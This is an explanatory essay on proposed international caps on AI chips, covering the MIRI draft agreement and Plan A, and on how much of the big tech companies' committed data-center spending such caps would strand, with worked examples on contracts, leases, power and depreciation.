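# Stranded data-center investment and limits on AI chips

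## What would a cap on AI chips limit, and when is an investment stranded?

A cap on AI chips limits how much AI computing hardware a country, or the world, may hold. Researchers who fear that AI could escape human control have proposed limits on computing hardware as part of an agreement between the United States and China. They reason that the most powerful AI systems need enormous numbers of chips, which governments can find and count. The companies that build AI data centers have signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars for chips, buildings and electricity. If a cap were set below the amount of hardware they expect to run, they could not legally use some of it.

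An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer users. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts measure them in H100-equivalents, with one Nvidia H100 counting as 1. To find a company's total, they multiply the number of chips of each type by that type's speed relative to an H100, then add the results. A company with 10,000 H100s and 4,000 newer chips that are 2.5 times as fast has 20,000 H100-equivalents. If it replaced the H100s with 4,000 more of the newer chips, it would still have 20,000 H100-equivalents, but with 8,000 chips instead of 14,000.

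A treaty would have to specify which speed to measure, because chips do arithmetic at several levels of numerical precision. The same new chip might count as 2.5 at one level and 5 at another, and under a binding cap that difference would be worth a lot of money. The treaty would also have to distinguish AI chips from gaming cards. The essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a proposal called Plan A, which would exempt consumer chips unless their production looked set to reach about twice current levels.

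### Stock, production and use

A stock cap limits how much hardware may exist at one time. Under a limit on yearly purchases, the stock can keep growing for years. Suppose a country may buy 4 million H100-equivalents a year and each chip lasts five years. The stock then climbs to 20 million, at which point each year's purchases only replace the chips that wear out. A limit on use lets companies own any number of chips but prohibits certain uses, such as training a model above a given size.

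These rules affect investors very differently. A purchase limit can block delivery of chips already on order, but it does not require owners to shut down running chips. Only a stock cap can force a company to shut down hardware that is doing legal work. Under a limit on use, the owner loses only the income from the forbidden work, so it may destroy less value than a stock cap.

How much harm a stock cap does depends on whether it cuts into installed stock, committed capacity or planned capacity. Installed stock is the chips already delivered and running. Committed capacity is not yet running, but companies have signed binding contracts for it. Planned capacity is everything companies intend to build, including both committed capacity and capacity they have announced but not contracted for.

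Suppose a hypothetical country has 10 million H100-equivalents installed and plans to add 14 million, of which 6 million are committed. If it completes all its plans, it will have 24 million. The table shows the effect of different caps if the allowance goes first to running chips and then to committed ones.

| Cap (millions of H100-equivalents) | Announced, uncontracted capacity dropped | Contracted capacity that cannot run | Running capacity switched off |
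|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

A cap of 16 million chips would remove a third of the country's expected computing power without forcing any company to break a contract or unplug a machine. The losses would mostly be hoped-for profit, along with some spending on land and design. Cutting another 3 million chips would cost far more per chip, because someone has already promised to pay for them. The planned spending reported in headlines is therefore a poor guide to the losses a cap would cause.

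### What makes an asset stranded

The present meaning of "stranded asset" comes from climate finance. Ben Caldecott and colleagues at the University of Oxford use the term for assets that lose value unexpectedly or prematurely, or that become liabilities. A standard example is a coal plant that closes fifteen years early because of a new carbon law. Changes in technology or demand can also strand assets.

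That breadth can cause confusion, because most people who write about stranded data centers have a market crash in mind. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) warned that data centers and chips could become stranded assets if the AI boom ends. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a set of policy proposals for Congress, recommends using them to build a public cloud. These assets would be stranded in Caldecott's sense, but by a crash rather than a cap. After a crash, chips are cheap and anyone may run them, so a government or a bargain hunter can put them back to work. Under a binding stock cap, a new owner could not run them without switching off other chips or moving them to a country with room under its own limit.

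A stranded asset also differs from a sunk cost, which is money already spent that the owner cannot recover. If a hypothetical data center cost $1 billion to build and equip, and its parts would sell for $200 million for other uses, then $800 million is sunk from the day it opens, even if business is excellent. If business is mediocre and the future income from running the site is worth only $700 million, the owner has made an ordinary business loss of $300 million. If a cap then forbids the site to run, its value falls to $200 million. The cap has stranded $500 million, which is the asset's value without the cap minus its value with it.

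The owner will have a strong incentive to put the figure at $800 million. If a cap took effect during a slump, when the site was worth little more than the resale value of its parts, the cap itself would strand almost none of the investment.

For an investment to count as stranded, the loss must also be unexpected. A company that builds after a cap is in force, knowing the rules, has accepted the risk, so its losses don't count. The definition doesn't settle whether losses count for companies that sign contracts while governments are still debating a cap.

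### Why chips

Anyone can copy an algorithm, a dataset or a finished model at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object that very few firms can make. *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 essay by a contributor to Plan A, names most of these firms: Nvidia and Huawei among the designers, and TSMC, Intel and SMIC among the manufacturers. Most of the chips end up in buildings the size of small towns that draw as much electricity as a power plant produces. About 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centers that governments could require companies to declare, according to the summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind Plan A. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the size and speed of a developer's computing resources among the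 facts that one party might want to verify about another.

A cap on chips limits hardware but not improvements in algorithms, which let developers do more with the same chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that algorithms have historically improved by a factor of three a year, meaning that each year developers need a third as much computation to train a model of a given ability. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips could do after three years what would have taken 27 times the hardware at the start. To keep the cap's original effect, a government would have to lower it every year, and it would eventually restrict chips that were safely under the limit when their owners bought them. Scher and colleagues chose the alternative of slowing down the research itself.

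### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. MIRI considers superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task, likely to cause human extinction. Under their draft, published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

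The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. It forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and requires neither for smaller ones. The upper limit is low by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. To enforce the limits, the coalition locates existing chips, tracks new ones from the factory and inspects what they are used for. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

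An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40 percent of that in training. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one, so a small unmonitored cluster is slow enough to tolerate. A data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cross the upper threshold in seven hours. Under the agreement, its owner would have to stop almost all training of large models but could still run inference on existing ones.

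The draft mainly limits how and where chips are used, and sets no low ceiling on their number. If the coalition decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene, whereas a violator could move quickly if the chips remained. Scher and colleagues accepted the shorter warning time to balance effectiveness against political viability, and they still expect costs for industry and financial markets. One of the strictest proposals available has therefore already been softened because of existing hardware, before any owner has lobbied against it.

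The softer version could still strand some buildings. Under the draft, the coalition would consolidate chips as well as locate them, and a data center whose chips were moved elsewhere would be left with an expensive building and a good power connection but no chips to use them.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, published *AI 2040*, which recommends "Plan A" in the form of a story. In the story, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move all of them into licensed data centers that each side may audit. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the group expects to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Today's AI companies continue to train models and sell services from the audited sites.

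Plan A caps hardware, but the cap rises very fast. A review titled *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a passage in which the participating countries hold their production of robots and computing hardware to fourfold growth a year, and the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. The first figure describes production and the second seems to describe a stock, but the difference is small at that pace, because if production quadruples every year, the latest year's output makes up three quarters of everything ever built. The summary from 80,000 Hours gives a slower figure, one doubling a year, which appears to refer to the growth of the economy. It says this limit is enforced by cap-and-trade in computing power (governments fix a total, issue permits and let the holders trade them).

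*Introducing Plan A* favors continued growth because it doubts that a standstill would last. The START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The paper also warns that, by its calculations, a hidden project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips could gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade.

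A hardware cap that starts around 2032 would probably strand few of the chips ordered in 2026, because most of them will be old or scrapped by then. In the story, demand exceeds the supply of permits and makes them expensive, so the cap limits what companies can build in the 2030s. An earlier cap could strand more of the 2026 chips, and its starting level would then matter far more than its growth rate.

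Plan A also sets worldwide ceilings by type of use. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports them as 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services that keep no record of what users type, 100 million for services with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee of this, and 100 billion for services with no such guarantee. The ceiling is lowest for the most private services, which are the hardest to inspect.

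Investors ought to worry more about another provision. If the agreement breaks down, each side can destroy the computing hardware that the other has built since signing, either with a remote kill switch or by attacking data centers placed in third countries, where an attack need not start a war. Anyone who financed a data center under Plan A would be lending against a building that a foreign government could disable, though the lender would know this in advance.

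### Other proposals and the state of diplomacy

Several other proposals would regulate how chips are used without limiting their number. Kokotajlo suggests, as an early step, requiring AI companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and at most 20 percent for research. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" AI research done by AI, through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes pacing as shifting computing power from risky research to inference. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable limits for a different purpose, which is to reward efficiency so that universities and small firms can compete and AI uses less energy.

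Governments have not agreed to a cap on AI chips. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports no limit on chips among the outcomes and notes that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare the verification that a cap would need, but its recommendation does not include a cap.

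If the United States and China ever negotiated numerical limits, they would want different formulas. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimated that the United States controlled about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. A cap based on existing holdings would lock in the American lead. A treaty could instead freeze the world total and divide it by population. China, with about 17 percent of the world's people, would then keep everything it has and gain a little, while the United States, with about 4 percent, would have to give up more than nine tenths of its running chips.

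## How much money has been committed to AI data centers?

By 30 September 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Amazon had signed contracts for about $1.6 trillion of future purchases. They had also signed leases, mostly for data centers, that had not yet begun and will cost about $650 billion over their full terms. These figures come from the companies' quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They are only a rough guide to what a cap on AI chips would affect, because some of the money will buy electricity, video rights and smart glasses.

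A purchase commitment is a signed obligation to pay for goods or services that the supplier has not yet delivered. The buyer discloses the amount in the notes to its accounts but records no debt on its balance sheet until delivery. Leases work in much the same way, with the debt appearing once the landlord hands over the building.

| Company | Purchase commitments ($ billions) | Leases not yet begun ($ billions) | What the purchase figure covers |
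|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 924.4 | 130.5 | Long-term contracts and open purchase orders, including electricity and content licenses |
| Meta | 454.5 | 355.7 | Non-cancelable contracts only, including headsets and smart glasses |
| Amazon | 159.6 + 94.8 | 164.9 | Property and equipment (159.6); energy, digital content and software (94.8) |

These numbers come from *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), a financial newsletter article that took them from the three companies' filings. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same totals for Alphabet, drawn from the same filing, and *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same figure for Meta's purchases. The Amazon numbers come only from Sean's article.

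Microsoft, another of the largest buyers, does not give a total for its purchase commitments in its report for the same date. It warns only that it may have to sign long-term commitments to get scarce supplies. The table also omits Oracle, which builds data centers for AI companies, and Nvidia, which must order chips and memory from manufacturers well before it can sell them.

Most of these commitments are very recent. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by almost $500 billion between March and June, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet locked in $811 billion of future spending on AI infrastructure* (2026), and by another $113 billion between June and September. Meta's SEC filing note *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) listed $237.7 billion of purchases and $182.9 billion of leases at the end of March. By the end of September, the combined total had nearly doubled to $810 billion. *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施*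 (2026), from the Chinese news site 金融界, gives a total of about $825 billion, which also includes some cloud computing that Meta may not have to pay for.

### Why the totals cannot be added

The table adds up to about $2.3 trillion, but this total does not measure what the three companies owe for AI hardware, partly because they count commitments differently. Many contracts let the price or quantity vary, and Meta and Amazon count only the minimum they must pay. According to Sean, Alphabet's September figure of $802.1 billion for contracts with more than a year to run counts the contractual maximum, but in its June filing Alphabet (2026) counted only minimums. If Alphabet changed its method over the summer, some of the $113 billion increase comes from that change rather than from new orders.

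The companies also treat cancellable orders differently. Alphabet's total includes about $122 billion beyond its multi-year contracts, most of it open purchase orders. Amazon leaves out open orders for normal operations that it can generally cancel. The same kind of server order could therefore count toward Alphabet's total but not Amazon's.

Adding the companies' commitments together would also count some of the money twice. In an invented example, Meta agrees to rent $10 billion of computing from Google, and Google orders $6 billion of servers to provide it. Together they report $16 billion of commitments, though only $6 billion of hardware will exist. The company that assembles the servers may in turn have ordered $4 billion of chips and memory for the same machines. This kind of overlap does occur, since computing that Meta rents from other companies is one of the main items in its total.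 Nobody outside the companies can tell how large the overlap is.

Revenue backlog, which is what customers have promised to pay a company in the future, can also be confused with the company's own spending commitments. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* defines it as commitments in customer contracts, mainly for Google Cloud, that the company has not yet recorded as revenue. Alphabet's backlog was $567.7 billion at the end of September, including $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake. Amazon's backlog was $578 billion. The headline of EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026) could mislead readers, because customers made these commitments to Amazon. Adding them to what Amazon has promised its suppliers would mix up income and expenses.

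### Chips, memory and servers

As of June, Alphabet had committed $707 billion under multi-year contracts. The "significant majority" of this was for long-term supply agreements, which reserve future production capacity for equipment for its data centers. By September, these agreements ran through 2032, with most of the payments due by the end of 2031.

Agreements of this kind can work like take-or-pay contracts, in which the buyer pays for a minimum quantity whether or not it uses it. A memory manufacturer that builds a factory for a few large customers wants assurance that they will still be paying when it opens. In return, the buyer gets a place in the queue during a shortage. Some suppliers also ask for payment in advance, according to a forecast by the research firm TrendForce in EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Buyers who pay in advance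 have already spent the contracted money before the chips are made.

Dell, which assembles AI servers, sold $16.4 billion of them in the quarter to 31 July 2026 and ended the quarter with $95 billion in unfilled orders. At that rate of sales, Dell would need almost six quarters to fill them.

Most of the commitments that Meta and Amazon report should be hard to escape, because Meta describes its commitments as non-cancelable and Amazon leaves out most cancelable orders. Their totals do not include the price of breaking a contract early, which would depend on terms that companies rarely publish. According to the filings, the buyer's duty to pay depends on the supplier's performance. A buyer might therefore owe nothing if a cap prevented the supplier from delivering chips, but would probably still have to pay if the chips arrived and the cap only prevented the buyer from switching them on.

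Some of the hardware that companies have ordered won't run in their own data centers. Alphabet began recording revenue from sales of complete TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026, and its supply agreements cover components for inventory as well as for its own use. Under national caps, a TPU that Google sells to a customer abroad would presumably count against the limit of the country where it runs.

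### Leases and rented computing

A lease can last far longer than a chip order. Alphabet's leases begin between 2026 and 2031 and run for one to 26 years. Meta's begin as late as 2036 and run for up to 30 years. The amounts in the table include all future rent, so they look more urgent than they are. If Meta's $355.7 billion were due evenly over 20 years, for example, Meta would owe about $18 billion a year.

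If chips last five years, a 20-year lease spans four sets of them. A company that signs such a lease has committed to the building and the power connection, and expects to keep buying chips to fill it, but most of those chips are not yet under contract. Lease totals are therefore a poor measure of how many chips tenants have already ordered, though they show how long tenants expect to need space for them.

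Alphabet describes its lease terms as non-cancelable. A tenant that no longer needs a building can try to sublet it or pay the landlord to end the lease, but a data center without permission to run AI chips would be hard to sublet for AI use.

Alphabet has also guaranteed payments by other companies. Its contingent commitments reached $98.5 billion in September, about $23 billion more than in June. They cover data-center rent, partners' purchases of power equipment, and some cases in which Alphabet might have to buy back AI chip systems from customers, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, in *Alphabet股價曾瀉逾13% AI風險敞口遠超1萬億美元*. Alphabet pays only under certain conditions, such as a tenant's default, so the table excludes this sum. If a tenant defaults, Alphabet may take over the lease and either use the building or sublet it. It can sometimes end a guarantee early by making a termination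 payment.

Companies that cannot build fast enough also rent computing from one another. Meta has up to $14.7 billion of such contracts, spread over five years, under which it owes less if the provider sells the capacity to someone else. A cap might make these contracts easier to leave, because if it made operating chips scarce, the provider could easily find another customer for any chips still allowed to run.

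### Construction

The three companies' totals do not show construction contracts separately, but Alphabet's accounts give some idea of how much building is under way. Its "assets not yet in service", which are mainly data-center equipment and buildings still in construction or assembly, rose from $78.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $122.8 billion in June and $145.3 billion in September. The June figure was about half the original cost of the technical infrastructure Alphabet had in service, which was $247.2 billion.

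Alphabet's spending on servers waiting in half-finished buildings doesn't fit neatly into either installed stock or committed capacity. The servers aren't running, so they aren't part of the installed stock. But Alphabet has already bought them, and canceling future orders would not recover the money.

Alphabet generally builds its data centers in phases over several years. It acquires land, constructs buildings, and then installs servers and network equipment. Servers and network equipment make up about 60 percent of the value of its technical infrastructure, and land, buildings and related assets make up the rest. A company that learns early enough of a coming cap on AI chips could finish one phase and not start the next.

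Building contracts are usually easier to end than leases. In the United States, they commonly let the owner stop work for any reason, as long as it pays the builder for what is already done and for the cost of stopping. The owner is left with an unfinished building but does not have to pay for the rest. Contracts for made-to-order equipment, such as transformers and turbines, may have stricter terms.

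### Electricity

Power contracts run about as long as leases. Alphabet's run for three to 26 years, with obligations as late as 2054. They generally include take-or-pay minimums, which the company owes whether or not it uses the power, and what it calls substantive termination fees.

Under a hypothetical contract, a data center may buy up to 1 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year at $60 each, and must pay for at least 80 percent of that amount even if it uses less. In a normal year it uses 900,000 megawatt-hours and pays $54 million. If a cap forced it to switch off chips and its use fell to 500,000 megawatt-hours, it would still owe the minimum of $48 million, including $18 million for electricity it did not use.

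Now suppose the site closes completely with 15 years left on the contract. The remaining minimum payments come to $720 million. If the termination fee is $300 million, paying it is better than paying for unused power. But if the owner can resell the electricity for $40 a megawatt-hour, it loses $20 on each of 800,000 megawatt-hours a year. That is $16 million a year, or $240 million over 15 years, so keeping the contract and reselling the power is better than paying the fee. Anyone can legally use the electricity, unlike an AI chip under a cap, so the full value of a power contract greatly overstates what its owner could lose.

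Company totals omit some power contracts. Meta gives no total for its clean-energy contracts with no fixed volume, which run for nine to 25 years. Such contracts commonly require the buyer to take whatever a wind or solar farm produces, so they can be binding even though their cost isn't known in advance. Amazon reports energy together with digital content and software, and counts only the minimum where terms vary, so its power commitments can't be isolated.

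### Money spent, contracted and announced

TrendForce expects the capital expenditure (capex) of nine large cloud companies to total $957 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. Capex is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The nine are Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and four Chinese companies. These totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses.

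Alphabet spent $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026. It would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan for the year, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter and expects to spend about $220 billion in 2026, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a report on the company's call with investors. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on the call that the company installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, which would be roughly 2.25 million a year. Both companies say their spending will rise significantly in 2027, but neither has given a figure.

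Adding a year's capex to the commitments would count some spending twice, because much of what companies have contracted for will become capex when they pay for it. Companies may record rent and cloud contracts as operating costs instead. It is more useful to compare the commitments that fall due in a given year with what the company plans to spend that year.

| Company | Due soon ($ billions) | Due later ($ billions) |
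|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, all purchase commitments | 213.4 by September 2027 | 711.0 |
| Meta, non-cancelable commitments | 45.9 in late 2026; 121.4 in 2027 | 287.3 |
| Amazon, property and equipment | 14.0 in late 2026; 63.9 in 2027 | 81.8 |

Amazon gives the most detailed schedule for later years. It owes $25.2 billion in 2028, $25.4 billion in 2029 and $28.9 billion in 2030, and very little after that. The amount Meta is contracted to pay in 2027 rose from $81.7 billion in June to $121.4 billion three months later. More than three quarters of Alphabet's total is due after the next twelve months because of its long supply agreements.

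Alphabet's commitments for the next twelve months are slightly larger than its entire capex plan for 2026, although they also include content and electricity. Amazon's $63.9 billion in commitments for 2027 is less than 30 percent of what it is spending in 2026, and it intends to spend much more in 2027. Part of the gap exists because Amazon leaves out orders it can cancel. Canceling those orders could still break contracts with customers who have already bought the computing. In EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026), Jassy says that Amazon's cloud capacity for 2027 is "largely sold out" and that a good part of 2028 is also sold. Amazon has therefore sold computing that depends on hardware it may not yet have committed to buy. Under a cap, its commitments to customers could be harder to escape than its orders to suppliers.

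The $1.5 trillion forecast for 2027 includes both contracted and planned spending. TrendForce recently raised its growth forecast for that year from 50 to 60 percent, which added almost $100 billion to the projected total. Because the forecast can change this much, it is a weak basis for deciding how much capacity to exempt from a cap.

Doubling the money does not double the number of chips. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise more than 90 percent, from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while shipments rise almost 36 percent. The average server would then cost about 40 percent more. Some of the increase pays for faster machines, which would count for more H100-equivalents under a cap, and some goes to memory makers, who can charge more during a shortage. The companies' dollar totals don't separate the two, so negotiators would have to ask for the number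 and type of chips on order.

### China's builders

TrendForce's forecast includes four Chinese companies, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, but the published version does not give separate spending figures for each. If Amazon and Alphabet account for about $420 billion of the $957 billion forecast for 2026, about $537 billion remains for the other seven companies. Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will spend a large part of that, so the Chinese share must be well below that amount, but the forecast does not allow a closer estimate.

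Even less is known about the Chinese companies' signed commitments. ByteDance is private and does not publish quarterly accounts. The other three are publicly listed and publish accounts, but they do not file Form 10-Q, so there are no Chinese figures equivalent to the September ones for Alphabet, Meta and Amazon. TrendForce's nine companies also do not include the state-owned telephone companies and local governments that build data centers in China.

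Spending is also an unreliable measure of how much computing power China is adding. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and many turn to domestic suppliers such as Huawei, so a dollar may buy them a different amount of computing power than it buys Google. Setting a cap requires knowing how many H100-equivalents Chinese companies have on order. The Chinese government could collect that number from its companies, but the United States would need a way to check it, because a country that expects to keep any chips it has already ordered has a reason to exaggerate its orders.

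## How much of that money would a cap destroy?

Alphabet, Meta and Amazon have contracted for roughly $2.3 trillion of purchases and leases, but that is not what they would lose under a cap on AI chips. They have not yet paid most of the money and could escape some of the contracts. Part of what they are buying would also stay useful, since a company that may not run AI chips can still sell land or electricity. To work out the loss on a single project, add what the company has spent to what it must still pay, then subtract what it can get back:

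Loss = spending to date that nobody will refund + payments still owed (or the cost of exiting them, if lower) − value from resale and other uses

Suppose a company has spent $300 million on a half-finished data center and owes another $200 million under contracts that it can exit for $80 million. It can sell the land and equipment for $150 million. If a cap stops the project, the company loses $230 million ($300 million plus $80 million minus $150 million), which is less than half of the $500 million it had spent or promised. If equipment has already run for some years, only the unused part of its cost counts as a loss, because the company has already benefited from the rest.

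### Money spent and profits never earned

Shareholders would measure the loss by the fall in market value. A project's market value is what its expected future income is worth today, so the fall includes profits the company hoped for but will never earn. For the $1 billion data center described earlier, whose parts would sell for $200 million, the formula gives a loss of $800 million. That overstates the damage from the cap if business was already poor. But if investors had expected income worth $1.5 billion, market value would fall by $1.3 billion.

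The two measures differ most for projects that have barely begun. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, models a 100-megawatt AI data center in the United States. It estimates the center's life-cycle value, the present value of all its expected cash flows, at roughly $10 billion. If a cap blocked such a project before the company had spent any money or signed any contracts, the formula would give a loss of zero, while the company's market value could fall by as much as $10 billion.

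That $10 billion depends on some generous assumptions. In the model, a GB200 (an Nvidia unit containing two GPUs) initially rents for $10 an hour and is in use 70 percent of the time. The company replaces its chips every four years, and each generation is about as profitable as the last. After twelve years, the site is still worth eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. A 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to the total, so by the same ratio a 30 percent fall in rents would cut it roughly in half. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of chips in late 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust the model's trends more than any specific figure.

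The company's accounts might show yet another number. Rajgopal (2026) explains the American accounting rule in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*. Equipment's book value is its original cost minus depreciation so far. If the company expects to get less cash than that from using and eventually selling the equipment, it must lower the book value to what a buyer would pay. The test usually covers a group of assets, so a company that switched off one hall of a profitable campus might not have to report a write-down.

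### Chips

Servers and network equipment make up about two thirds of the cost of an AI data center, and they lose value faster than the rest. Companies spread the cost of this equipment over the years they expect to use it. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects these periods from annual reports. The table includes CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips.

| Company | Server life in the accounts | Latest change |
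|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, 5 for some servers | Cut some from 6 to 5 in January 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Raised most to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | None stated |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | None stated |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Raised from 5 to 6 in January 2023 |

Amazon said it made the change because AI was developing faster, and the change reduced its 2025 profit by $1 billion. Meta made a change in the opposite direction on the same day, which added $2.59 billion to its profit.

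Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, thinks the big technology companies overestimate how long their hardware will stay useful. According to Rajgopal, Burry estimates that the largest of them will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagrees and says software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

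Zeoli (2026) argues in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that chips outlast their accounting lives but earn most of their money early. Google shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch. At one American supercomputing center, technicians replaced fewer than 1 percent of the A100 and H100 cards each year. Rents fall much faster than chips fail. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, and the same model rented for $1.02 to $1.58 in 2026. Those rents are still well above the running cost of about $0.40 an hour, and in August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029.

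The loss on a single chip can depend heavily on how it is measured. Zeoli follows an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network. After running costs, it earned about $50,000 in its first two years, and he expects it to earn about $51,000 more over the next four. If a cap had shut it down after two years, the owner would already have made a profit. With the chip depreciated over six years, the books would still show $26,700 of undepreciated cost, the figure used in the loss formula. The owner would also give up the $51,000 of expected income. Rents were unusually high in 2023, at more than $8 an hour, so a chip bought in 2026 may take longer to pay for itself.

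The dispute over depreciation therefore affects estimates of how much value a cap would destroy. If $26 billion of servers have run for two years, $17.3 billion of their cost is still undepreciated assuming a six-year life, but only $8.7 billion assuming the three-year life that pessimists favor. If Burry is right, some of the value on the companies' books is already gone, so a cap could not destroy it.

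If a cap keeps a chip switched off, its owner can do little else with it. Under national caps, the owner might still sell it abroad if export controls allowed, but Rajgopal describes the market for used AI chips as thin, with prices that swing between shortages and gluts. The owner could also store the chip as a replacement for an older one that wears out, but the stored chip would earn nothing while more efficient models came onto the market.

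Companies would, however, get to choose which chips to switch off. A company with an old and a new campus would usually close the old one, because its chips use more electricity for the same work and have already earned much of what they ever will. The cap would strand the company's least valuable chips, even if the newest ones had put it over its limit. But the company would have to switch off many old chips to make room for new ones. Adding 1,000 new chips that count as 2.5 H100-equivalents each would mean switching off 2,500 H100s.

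### Buildings, cooling and power

The rest of a data center lasts much longer than the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume 15 years for the building, power and cooling equipment, and four for chips. When a cap arrives, these longer-lived assets have more of their useful life left, so more of the money spent on them could be lost, but more of them could also serve another customer.

The shell and interior account for only 9 percent of the construction cost of a liquid-cooled American data center, according to *Data centre construction cost trends* by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend. These buildings are also hard to reuse. Fortune (2026) describes campuses of millions of square feet in places like the Arizona desert, with racks too heavy for the usual raised floors, so they stand on concrete slabs. Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers* (2026) warns that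 such specialized buildings are difficult to sell or lease for other purposes and could end up as abandoned warehouses.

Ordinary cloud servers, which a cap on AI chips would not restrict, are the most obvious replacement. But cloud services might not need so much space so far from cities. They also tend to need more backup power than AI data centers, some of which can tolerate interruptions, so the new tenant might have to pay for extra equipment.

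Most of the construction money goes into electrical equipment (48 percent) and mechanical equipment, mainly cooling (33 percent). Factories and ordinary data centers can reuse the chillers, cooling towers and backup generators if moving them is worth the cost. The pipes that carry liquid to racks of GPUs probably have only scrap value. Large transformers are scarce, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that North American buyers wait more than two years on average for one. But manufacturers build them to order, so a transformer made for one site may not suit another.

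A grid connection may be the easiest part to reuse. Columbia Law School points to old coal plants whose connections now serve solar farms, wind farms and batteries. But keeping a connection can be expensive. Under a 2025 Ohio rule for data centers of at least 25 megawatts, the owner must pay for most of the capacity it reserves, even if it uses less. The commitment lasts at least eight years after an initial period in which demand builds up, and the owner owes an exit fee if it leaves early.

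Some campuses also have their own power plants. MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025), which uses figures from the consultancy McKinsey, puts the cost of generation and transmission at $2.2 billion to $3.2 billion per gigawatt. A gas plant can run for decades and sell its electricity to anyone if it has a grid connection. The turbines would also find buyers, since customers face long waits for new ones and The Information reports that the manufacturer GE Vernova has been raising its prices.

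These resale values might fall sharply under a strict cap. Turbines and transformers are scarce partly because data centers are buying so many of them. If a cap stopped dozens of campuses at once, their owners would all be selling this equipment just after some of its largest buyers had stopped buying.

### A one-gigawatt campus stopped at three stages

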